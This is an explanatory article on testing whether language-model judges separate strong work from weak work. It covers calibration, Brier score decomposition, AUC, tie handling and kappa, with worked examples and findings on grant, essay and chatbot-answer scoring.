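# Testing whether language model feedback separates strong work from weak work

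## What does it mean for feedback to separate strong work from weak work?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now assess work that only people used to assess, including school essays, research papers, funding proposals and computer code. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge, or judge. It reads a piece of work and returns a score, a choice or written comments, usually within seconds and for very little money. People can act on the result only if it changes with the quality of the work.

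Suppose a funder with money for one proposal asks a model to assess two. The model gives each a 7 out of 10. In both reviews, it praises a timely question and a clear plan, raises a concern about the sample, and asks for more detail on the budget. Nothing in either review is false or careless, but one proposal is much better than the other, and the funder still has no idea which to pick.

Something close to this happens with real proposals. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six freely downloadable models on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, gave most applicants similar, good scores. On a scale of 1 to 6, its scores had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 0.3, compared with about 0.8 for the human reviewers, and its average score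 was higher than theirs in all four funding rounds.

### What a judge receives and what it returns

A judge normally receives the task (such as an essay question or a call for proposals), the work and a rubric, which lists the qualities to assess. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual formats. In pointwise judging, the model scores one piece alone, for instance from 1 to 10, often after writing out an analysis. In pairwise judging, it sees two pieces and names the better one or declares a tie. For factual tasks, the prompt may also include a correct answer to compare against. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) tested five formats, including a coarser one in which the model only accepts or rejects the work.

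Written comments can accompany any of these formats. A tester can also turn scores into choices, which makes the formats more similar than they look. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) treats an 8 for one answer and a 6 for another as a preference for the first.

To check whether the preference is right, the tester needs a reference label, an independent measure of quality. For essays the label is usually a score from human raters, for code it may be a suite of tests, and for other work it can be a later outcome. Some labels deserve more trust than others. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, used American school essays on which human raters agree at 0.745, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reviewers agree much less about proposals. In the UK data, individual reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.24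 on average, and Thelwall and colleagues doubt that outcomes could show which proposals were good, since a sound vaccine project may fail because of unforeseeable side effects. The tester must also choose how to combine expert scores. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, worked with Swedish applications that different panels had scored for different programmes, and concluded that no single way of merging the scores was correct.

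So "much the better proposal" means better according to the best reference available. When the judge and the label disagree, the label is sometimes wrong.

### Tone, calibration, consistency and discrimination

Readers tend to trust feedback for reasons that have little to do with whether it separates strong work from weak work. The most visible reason is a measured tone, a property of the prose that comes from balancing praise and criticism without gushing or cruelty. In a wine shop where every bottle has a card describing bright fruit and a slightly short finish, the cards may seem considered, but no customer would notice if someone swapped them between bottles.

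Calibration is agreement between stated values and what happens on average. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives a medical example, in which 30% of the patients for whom a well-calibrated model predicts a 30% risk go on to have the event. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated over a year, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Professional forecasts are far better than this, but they can have a milder form of the same weakness. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that the US National Weather Service's rain probabilities were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination.

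Consistency is how closely a judge repeats its own assessment when asked again. A judge can be perfectly consistent without responding to differences in the work, like the thermometer welded to one reading that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. To test for this problem, they gave seven model judges scientific claims and asked whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits to the claims should not have changed the verdict, such as reordering the clauses or changing the register. Others should have changed it, such as deleting a "may" or extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Three human annotators decided which edits altered what was claimed.

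The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The first figure is high partly by design, because the judges were compared at settings where at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same, so the second figure is more informative. The edits that mattered changed only a few words, which makes this a harder test than telling a good proposal from a poor one. Even so, the result shows that a judge with steady verdicts can still miss most of the changes that matter.

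AI reviewers that give consistent ratings can also disagree widely with each other. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. The two most consistent, named Jev and Sonnet, changed their rating on a second review in only 5% and 6% of cases. Jev rated 99% of the papers weak accept or higher, while Sonnet was one of two severe reviewers that rated only 7 to 17% that highly. For comparison, the machine learning conference ICLR accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions in 2026. The six reviewers also had limited agreement on which papers were better. Rank correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so they cannot all have the order right.

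Discrimination is how well a judge's assessments rank stronger work above weaker work, whatever scale they use. A teacher who ranks every essay correctly but never gives even the best more than 5 out of 10 discriminates perfectly and is badly calibrated. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, allow for the same pattern in model judges, where a model may distinguish about as wide a range of quality as human raters do while being systematically stricter or more lenient.

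### Severity, compression and AUC

That teacher's fault is severity, a tendency to score all work lower than the reference. The opposite is leniency. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured both in twelve models on 977 Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet all twelve correlated with the human scores about equally well, between 0.47 and 0.56. A school that chose a model by correlation alone could end up with one anywhere in that 219-point range without knowing it.

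Scores are compressed when they fall in a narrow band of the scale, so that different work gets similar scores. Rangel and Davalos found compression in all 18 open-weight models they ran on 1,000 essays. On a scale of 1 to 6, 97% of the models' scores were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that human raters had scored 6, and an average of 2.15 to essays that human raters had scored 1.

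The average error doesn't reveal compression, because marks that are too high for weak essays cancel marks that are too low for strong ones. One model, Kimi-K2.6, had an average error of a hundredth of a point but compressed the scale like the rest. Adding a constant to every score would correct a judge that is only too severe, but it would not reduce compression.

AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination directly. It is the chance that a randomly drawn strong piece gets a higher score than a randomly drawn weak one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means the judge always scores the strong piece higher, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Medical researchers also use AUC. In *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, it is the chance that a breast cancer model assigns a higher risk to a malignant case than to a benign one. A judge that gives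 everything 7 out of 10 has an AUC of 0.5, even if its comments are thoughtful. AUC does not measure severity, since taking two points off every score leaves it unchanged.

### What the feedback is for

*Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, distinguishes the quality of a forecast from its value to someone making a decision. Its example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps almost nobody. Feedback on work needs the same distinction, because people who select work, people who set pass marks and people who write need different things from it.

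**Selection** requires a judge to rank candidates correctly. A judge's harshness doesn't affect a funder's choice of one proposal from two, or ten from a hundred, if it is equally harsh to everyone. But the ranking has to hold among the candidates competing with each other. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across the whole collection, its scores correlated with the reference at 0.47, which many teams would accept. Yet choosing the top-scoring answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over choosing at random.

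Much of the 0.47 correlation came from prompts whose answers were all good or all bad, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. Ties made the scores even less useful for choosing. In Landesberg's example, four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that ties them all leaves the choice to chance, with an expected value of about 0.74. Coarse formats make ties common. Gondara and colleagues found that accept-or-reject verdicts produced a tie for first place in 77 to 78% of prompts.

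**A pass mark** works only if the judge ranks work near the mark correctly and the mark is set in the right place. A judge can be good at spotting very strong and very weak work and still get many pass/fail decisions wrong, because so much work falls in between. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates how much work is close to the mark, using ratings from ICLR 2026 and a simple model that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings. In this model, changing one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by a single level would flip the decision for about 30% of submissions.

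Sunkavalli's essays illustrate both requirements. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the essays had a passing human score but a failing score from one severe, low-cost model. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the model's average severity and corrected for it. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. The correction put the mark in roughly the right place, but about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of it. Some of these mismatches surely reflect noise in the human scores, which came from essay-correction websites with no record of who did the marking. The rest are disagreements about particular essays, which no uniform shift in the scores can remove.

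**A writer revising a draft** needs to know how good it is on a meaningful scale and which parts are weak. A comparison with another draft doesn't show this, since both may be poor. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) similarly says that grading and educational feedback require calibrated absolute judgments and so rely on pointwise scoring. Calibration matters here too, and discrimination has to work within a single piece, between its argument and its evidence, or between the current version and the last.

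Halo, the spread of one overall impression into scores that should be separate, interferes with that. A well-phrased essay, for example, also gets good marks for its evidence. Sunkavalli found halo in the models' sub-scores, but no credible sign that it was worse than among trained human raters. Requesting each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved it in a group of cheaper models. The experiment by Chen and colleagues also bears on revision. Deleting a hedge changed the verdict in only 21% of cases. In reverse, the same pairs correspond to a writer toning down an overclaim and resubmitting the draft, which would leave the verdict unchanged about four times in five.

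### Why a narrow band of scores is only a warning

If a model gives two proposals a 7, that is a reason to suspect it can't tell them apart, but it does not prove it. Scores of 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3 are close together but may still rank the proposals in the right order. A judge that picked scores at random from 1 to 10 would seem to draw clear distinctions, even though its scores had nothing to do with quality.

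Gemma's average scores for the UK proposals had well under half the spread of the human reviewers' scores, but they still preserved some of the reviewers' ordering. Thelwall and colleagues ran Gemma ten times on each proposal, with slightly different wording, and averaged the results. Four scores of 4 and one of 5, for example, average 4.2, which hints at a proposal a little better than a plain 4. Averaging probably narrows the spread somewhat, since it evens out chance variation between runs, but it also reveals differences that a single whole number would hide. By their estimate, someone who used these averages to pick the better of two proposals would agree with the reviewers between 57 and 61% of the time, a modest gain over a coin toss.

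A model that gives two answers the same score may still be able to tell which is better. Landesberg took 3,662 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had scored equally, although the reference preferred one of them, and had the same model compare the two directly. It picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy rose with the gap in quality, from 66.3% where the gap was small to 94.1% where it was large.

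## Why can a well-calibrated judge still tell you nothing?

A funder could ask a judge for the chance that each proposal will succeed, which is more precise than a score of 7 out of 10. But a judge who knows nothing about the individual proposals can still be well calibrated by giving every proposal the base rate, which is the share of all proposals that succeed. In the same way, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of days.

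Weather forecasters faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. They developed a score that can be split into two parts, which measure calibration and how well the forecasts tell cases apart.

### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. Let pᵢ be the probability that a judge gives to proposal i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the proposal succeeds and 0 if it fails. For N proposals,

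Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

This is the average squared error, so lower is better. A judge that gives a proposal 0.7 incurs a penalty of 0.09 if the proposal succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure on a yes-or-no question.)

To see why exaggeration doesn't pay, suppose a proposal really has a chance s of success and the judge states p. The penalty is (1 − p)² with probability s, and p² with probability 1 − s. On average it is

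s(1 − p)² + (1 − s)p² = (p − s)² + s(1 − s)

The judge can't change s(1 − s). The other term is smallest when p equals s, so the judge gets its best score by answering honestly. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

Brier pointed out that a forecaster with no skill in telling one day from another scores best by stating the base rate every time. He also wrote that good calibration, meaning a close match between forecast and observed frequencies, does not show how useful the forecasts are, because their usefulness depends on how often the forecaster commits to values near 0 or 1.

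### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms. The derivation takes two steps, and the first reuses the algebra above.

Put all the proposals that receive the same value into one group. Group k contains nₖ proposals, the judge gives each of them pₖ, and a share sₖ of them succeed. The average penalty in the group is (pₖ − sₖ)² + sₖ(1 − sₖ). Averaging over the groups, with larger groups counting for more, gives

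Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − sₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) sₖ(1 − sₖ)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second measures how much each group mixes successes and failures, and it is zero only if no group contains both.

The second step compares that remaining mixture with the mixture in the whole pile. If b is the base rate, then

b(1 − b) = Σ (nₖ/N) sₖ(1 − sₖ) + Σ (nₖ/N)(sₖ − b)²

Both sides come to b − b², because the success rates of the groups average out to b. Substituting this into the previous line gives Murphy's result:

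Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − sₖ)²
- Resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(sₖ − b)²
- Uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Resolution is how far the groups' success rates differ from the base rate. Higher resolution improves the score by lowering it. Uncertainty depends only on the set of proposals and is highest when half of them succeed.

Raw Brier scores from different piles shouldn't be compared, because the uncertainty term depends on each pile's base rate. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) gives the example of two diagnosticians who score 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. The disease is present in 10% of the first one's patients and 45% of the second one's, so uncertainty is 0.09 for the first and about 0.25 for the second. Despite having the better raw score, the first diagnostician did worse than someone who stated the base rate for every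 patient, while the second did slightly better.

Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains calibration error and resolution with less algebra. Calibration error is how much the judge's Brier score would improve if each of its values were replaced with the observed success rate of the corresponding group. Resolution is how much better the corrected judge would score than one that always states the base rate.

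### Three judges

Suppose 40 out of 100 proposals succeed, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Three judges assess them.

| Judge | Values given | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.7 for 50, of which 35 succeed; 0.1 for the other 50, of which 5 succeed | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.95 and 0.6 for the same two groups | 0.156 | 0.09 | 0.306 |

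A and B are both perfectly calibrated. Suppose the funder can afford 40 projects. A's numbers don't distinguish between projects, so the funder would have to pick at random and could expect 16 successes. Using B's numbers, it could pick from the better group and expect 28.

C has the worst Brier score of the three, but the funder would still get 28 successes with it, as with B, because both sort the proposals into the same groups. (B and C have the same AUC, 0.81, while A's is 0.5.) A funder with records of past results can correct C's scores to match B's by reading 0.95 as 0.7 and 0.6 as 0.1. Because A gave all 100 proposals the same score, 0.4, replacing that number with another can't separate them, and somebody would have to review the proposals again.

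The formula for resolution shows why C is easy to repair. It contains the success rates of the groups but not the values pₖ, so the labels on the groups don't affect resolution. A tester can therefore also calculate resolution for marks out of 10 or verbal grades without first converting them to probabilities.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, calls one forecaster "sufficient" for another if someone could imitate the second using only the first one's forecasts, with some added randomness if necessary. B is sufficient for A, since anyone can ignore B's values and write 0.4, but A is not sufficient for B. B and C are sufficient for each other. Bröcker shows that a forecaster who is sufficient for another always has at least as much resolution as the other.

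### Other scores and another decomposition

Bröcker extends the decomposition from squared error to every strictly proper score, meaning one where only the honest forecast gets the best expected score. The extension also covers questions with more than two outcomes, which would include an essay grade from 1 to 6. Calibration error and resolution are still average distances, but each score measures distance differently. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, A scores 0.67, B 0.47 and C 0.91, which is the same order as before.

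Yates splits the Brier score differently, without grouping the forecasts:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + variance of the forecasts + (average forecast − b)² − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

The third term measures how severe or lenient a judge is. Judge C's average forecast is 0.775, although only 40% of the proposals succeed, and this leniency adds 0.141 to its score. Yates considers the covariance central to forecasting skill because it measures how much the forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes.

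Covariance and resolution can rate the same judge differently. B and C sort the proposals identically, but C's covariance is 0.053 and B's is 0.09. C's two values are 0.35 apart and B's are 0.6 apart, so covariance also penalises C for compression. Resolution, however, ignores direction. Yates imagines a stock analyst who forecasts 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on before days when the market rises, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on before all other days. The analyst's resolution is perfect, but a higher number doesn't mean that a rise is more likely. Testing whether better work gets higher marks therefore requires checking the direction as well.

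### The bias from grouping forecasts

Murphy's decomposition is easy to apply when a judge uses only a few values. A judge that gives scores like 0.62, 0.63 and 0.71 may never repeat a value, so testers usually group the scores into bins, such as bins one-tenth wide. Binning can make a judge seem more discriminating than it is.

A fourth judge could sort the 100 proposals at random into ten equal groups without reading them. Some groups would contain more successes than others by chance, so this judge's resolution would average about 0.022, nearly a quarter of B's. With 100 groups of one proposal each, every group's success rate is 0 or 1, so any judge would reach the maximum resolution of 0.24.

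*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) concludes that a decomposition calculated from a sample generally overstates what recalibration could achieve. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, also warn that Murphy's terms are biased estimates and that their size is often hard to interpret.

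Calibration error and resolution also depend on the method used to estimate them. Siegert decomposed 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the previous one. Using five bins gave a calibration error of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.125, while fitting a smooth curve gave 0.010 and 0.113. Binned terms also don't add up exactly to the Brier score, because they are calculated from the average forecast in each bin rather than the individual forecasts.

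### What language models know about their own answers

Researchers have tested the difference between calibration and discrimination most thoroughly on a model's confidence in its own answers. The tester collects the model's answer to a question and a number for how likely that answer is to be right, then checks the answer. This is easier to study than assessing proposals because most of the questions have a known answer.

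Many of these studies report expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. ECE does not measure resolution, so Judges A and B would both have an ECE of 0.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) shows how misleading good calibration can be. It compares two measures of confidence on 842 questions, of which small Qwen2.5 models answered 28% correctly. One was the model's stated confidence, chosen from five labels ranging from certainty to no idea. The other was the level of agreement among ten answers to the same question. Stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.033 compared with 0.068), but also half the resolution (0.032 compared with 0.064) and a worse Brier score. It was well calibrated largely because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the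 ten sets of questions, it never exceeded 0.5 after calibration.

Stated confidence still did better than Judge A, scoring 0.17 where always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.20. Other cases are closer to Judge A. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) built a detector in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* for questions on which a model gives an outdated answer even though it has learned the newer one. They calibrated the detector on separate data, but its AUC was only 0.47 to 0.66. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that in some datasets, models were well calibrated on average but gave similar confidence to right and wrong answers.

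*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results on how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For realistic factual questions, AUC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Some of these figures come from older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

To show what such a figure means, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They gave the correct answers higher confidence on average, but with a lot of overlap, and then made the calibration nearly perfect. The AUC was 0.71. Refusing to answer when confidence was low could cut errors from 25% to 5%, but the simulated model then lost 52% of its correct answers. At an AUC of 0.85 it still lost about 28% of them, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

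Even this understates the problem, because the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model refuses. At that point, the model answers 36% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about one in eight of its answers is wrong.

Other results fall both below and above that range. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, tested more than ten methods on 347,496 answers from six open models, in fields including medicine, law and finance. No method had an average AUC above 0.672. They describe a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration, but their best-calibrated method had an AUC of 0.670, almost the highest of any method, so the trade-off hardly exists among the best methods. The low maximum AUC seems the more important finding. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports AUCs of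 0.80 to 0.96 on a narrower task in Portuguese and English, so good discrimination is clearly possible, at least when the questions are limited in kind.

### Where better discrimination comes from

If A can improve only by looking at the proposals again, new information should raise a model's AUC, but rearranging old information should not. Two studies fit this well. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence on mathematics problems before and after solving them. Its AUC rose from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.79, presumably because working through the problems gave it something to base its confidence on.

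*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested the opposite approach, applying more mathematics to a model's existing judgments. The task was to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each read 200 cases, half of them with violations, and gave an overall probability for each case and a score for every paragraph of facts. A "fusion" pipeline then combined the paragraph scores using several formulas for weighing evidence.

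The pipeline did not improve discrimination. AUC went from 0.83 to 0.82 for Opus and from 0.85 to 0.78 for GPT-5.5, differences that could be due to chance in a sample of this size. A simple statistical model based on word frequencies did about as well, at 0.83. The pipeline also made both models' calibration much worse, raising ECE from 0.16 to 0.46 for Opus and from 0.21 to 0.46 for GPT-5.5.

Saka attributes the damage to the base rate. Violations made up about 90% of the training cases, and one of the formulas treated any paragraph with a score below 0.9 as evidence against a violation. In one case, Opus gave nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97 and put the overall chance of a violation at 0.70. The formula turned those nine scores into a chance of 0.12, although the Court had found a violation. A plain average of the same scores gives 0.79.

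### When calibration matters

Calibration matters a great deal when a decision depends on the judge's stated chance of error. Under Saka's rule, a machine decides a case if the chance of an error, multiplied by the cost of that error, is less than the cost of a human review. The rule works only if the stated chance is accurate.

Suppose the funder applies this rule to the 100 proposals. A review costs £300 and always reaches the right decision, while funding a failure or rejecting a success costs £2,000. The machine should then decide only when its chance of being wrong is below 15%.

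With Judge A's scores, the funder reviews every proposal and spends £30,000. With B's, it rejects the weaker group automatically, which loses five good proposals at a cost of £10,000, and spends £15,000 reviewing the rest, for a total of £25,000. With C's, it funds the whole better group without review because C scores that group at 0.95. Fifteen of those projects fail, which costs £30,000, and reviewing the other group brings the total to £45,000. The funder therefore does better with A, whose scores don't separate good proposals from bad ones, than with C, which ranks the proposals as well as B does.

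So the Brier score's penalty for C is appropriate if the funder is going to act on C's numbers as they stand. The funder could avoid the loss by relabelling the numbers first, but that requires enough past results to know how often the predicted outcome follows a 0.95 from C, and a new funding scheme has none.

Calibration across a whole collection may not be enough for this purpose either. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, one model had an ECE of 0.045 in Portuguese overall but 0.312 on items about dates and times. Part of that gap comes from the small number of date and time items, since ECE tends to be too high in small samples. Even so, using a single confidence threshold for all requests would be risky with that model, because the same confidence score would correspond to a different accuracy on dates and times than on everything else.

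## Which statistics show how well a judge separates work?

Resolution, a component of the Brier score, measures how much success rates differ between groups of work sorted by the judge's scores. It doesn't show whether higher-scored groups succeed more often, and it depends on how the tester forms the groups. Counting pairs avoids both problems. For every pair of work samples with different reference labels, the tester checks which one the judge scored higher.

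### AUC and other pair counts

When the labels have only two values, such as success and failure, this count gives the AUC. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, use AUC to test models' confidence in their own answers. They prefer it to calibration measures because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale even when it ranks the answers usefully.

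With S strong pieces and W weak ones, there are S × W pairs to compare, and

AUC = (pairs where the strong piece scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (S × W)

The 100 proposals in the earlier example include 40 successes and 60 failures, which makes 2,400 pairs of one success and one failure. Judge A gives every proposal 0.4, so all the pairs tie and its AUC is 1,200/2,400 = 0.50. Judge B's higher group contains 35 successes and 15 failures, and its lower group contains 5 successes and 45 failures. It scores the success higher in 35 × 45 = 1,575 pairs and the failure higher in 5 × 15 = 75, and it ties the other 750. Its AUC is (1,575 + 375)/2,400 = 0.8125. Judge C sorts the proposals the same way, so it has the same AUC.

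When labels have more than two levels, as essay marks do, pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs with different labels that the judge puts in the right order. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy, minus 1, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows. A tau of 0.2 is then the same result as a pairwise accuracy of 60%, although 0.2 looks much worse.

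These measures all give each pair they count the same weight, whether the two works differ a little or a lot in quality. They also depend only on order. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a worker with paralegal experience who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 is good enough to use. A judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 orders every pair correctly, but it would reject all five summaries, while the worker would accept three.

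Real judges differ from people by similar amounts. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 set-ups of various models with ratings from people with experience of the relevant job. All 33 ordered the responses better than chance, but their estimates of the share of acceptable responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with the workers' figure of 61.1%.

### What ties cost

Suppose ten works have true quality q = 1, 2, ..., 10, and a judge scores each one 6 + 0.1q. The scores are severely compressed, running only from 6.1 to 7.0, but all 45 pairs are in the right order.

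Now suppose the judge reports whole numbers, rounding halves up. The four weakest works get a 6 and the six strongest get a 7. Only 4 × 6 = 24 pairs still have different scores, and the other 21 tie. The table shows how much the choice of statistic affects the result.

| Statistic | Scores from 6.1 to 7.0 | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, leaving out ties | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy, ties count as half | 1.00 | 0.77 |
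| Pairwise accuracy, ties count as errors | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Weighted kappa (squared gaps) | 0.17 | 0.25 |

A tester who left out ties would report perfect accuracy for the rounded scores. But someone who used those scores to pick the best work would have to choose at random among the six pieces tied for the top score, with an expected quality of 7.5.

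Lyu and Thompson found that Llama-3.3-70B gave different scores in only 5.1% of the pairs on which workers had a preference. It was right in 63.1% of those, the same as the median set-up's accuracy with ties included. With ties counted as half, its accuracy was 50.7%, so it was almost useless for choosing between responses. To make such cases visible, Lyu and Thompson report three figures together: accuracy with ties counted as half, accuracy on the pairs the judge orders, and the share of pairs it orders.

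A finer scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. In Landesberg's test of choosing among chatbot answers, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two-thirds of the pairs tied. Its accuracy was 67.6% excluding ties and 55.2% including them. It picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

Forcing a choice doesn't always prevent ties either. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small open models which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, then asked again with the passages in reverse order. They counted contradictory answers as a tie. On one set of queries, Qwen-3-8B chose the better passage both times in 51% of pairs, chose the worse one both times in 4%, and contradicted itself in 45%. Its accuracy is therefore 51%, 73% or 93%, depending on whether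 ties are counted as errors, counted as half-correct or excluded.

The 51% is about twice what chance would give, because someone tossing a coin for each answer would choose the better passage both times in only 25% of pairs. Still, a user who asked once about every pair would not get 93%. When someone has to choose, it is sensible to count each tie as half credit, since that gives the expected result of settling ties at random.

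Kendall's tau has several versions that treat ties differently. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) lists four that an annual competition for translation metrics has used over the years. For the ten rounded scores above, these give 0.07, 0.53, 0.73 and 1.00, so a tau is hard to interpret unless you know which formula produced it.

Some versions also reward a judge for tying all its scores on sentences it finds difficult. When all the scores for a sentence tie, tau is undefined, and the competition dropped that sentence from the average. When Deutsch and colleagues sorted one metric's scores into a few wide bins, more sentences dropped out and the metric's average correlation rose by a large margin.

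A tie can also be the right answer. In the competition's English–German data, experts gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs, mostly because neither contained an error. Deutsch and colleagues therefore propose a version of pairwise accuracy that credits a judge for a tie when the reference scores are also tied. This suits a judge that must recognise equally good work, but it doesn't help a funder choosing between proposals of unequal quality.

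### Pearson correlation and kappa

Pearson correlation is the covariance of scores and labels divided by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches its maximum of 1.00 when a judge's scores rise in a straight line with quality. Adding a constant to every score or shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change it, so the scores from 6.1 to 7.0 get 1.00.

A curved relationship lowers Pearson correlation even if every pair is in the right order, and a single extreme case can raise it. Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's applied to ranks, is less sensitive to both problems. When Deutsch and colleagues added one far-off point to a small, noisy set of scores, Pearson correlation became 0.99, while Kendall's tau was 0.82. Landesberg recalibrated five judges with curves that never reversed the order of two scores. The judges' overall Pearson correlation rose by about 23% on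 average, but the benefit from selecting the top-scoring answer hardly changed.

Cohen's kappa measures whether two raters give the same verdict, after allowing for chance. If Pₒ is the share of cases in which they agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the usual formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

This treats a 5 against a 6 as badly as a 1 against a 6. Weighted kappa makes larger gaps cost more, and the most common version squares them:

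weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap if the scores were paired at random)

For the five case summaries, every gap is 4, so the average squared gap is 16. Random pairing would give 20. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 16/20 = 0.20, although the Pearson correlation and tau are both 1. The low kappa is appropriate if the judge will replace a human marker on the same scale, but it is a poor measure of whether the judge can tell good summaries from bad ones.

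In the table, rounding raises weighted kappa from 0.17 to 0.25 because it moves some scores closer to the true values, even though it also erases the order of 21 pairs. A team that tuned a judge to maximise weighted kappa could therefore make it worse at choosing between works.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports one check in which human preferences matched on 49 of 50 items, but it omits kappa because the labels were deliberately lopsided. In an extreme case, if one rater gives all 50 items the same label and the other differs on one item, agreement is 98% but kappa is 0.

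*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a large gap between agreement and kappa for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, which imply chance agreement of about 0.69. The paper attributes the gap to balanced labels, but this seems backwards, since balanced labels lower chance agreement and so narrow the gap.

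### Discrimination near a cutoff or at the top

An overall figure averages over easy and hard comparisons. With the ten rounded scores, AUC is a perfect 1.00 if "strong" means a quality of 5 or more, but 0.79 if it means 8 or more. Among the six best works, AUC is 0.50, and the judge can't separate any of them. A funder with money for two projects needs a judge that can separate works within that top group.

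Real judges can have the same problem at the top of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, but two Qwen3 models gave mostly scores near 10, which leaves little room to distinguish a good solution from an excellent one.

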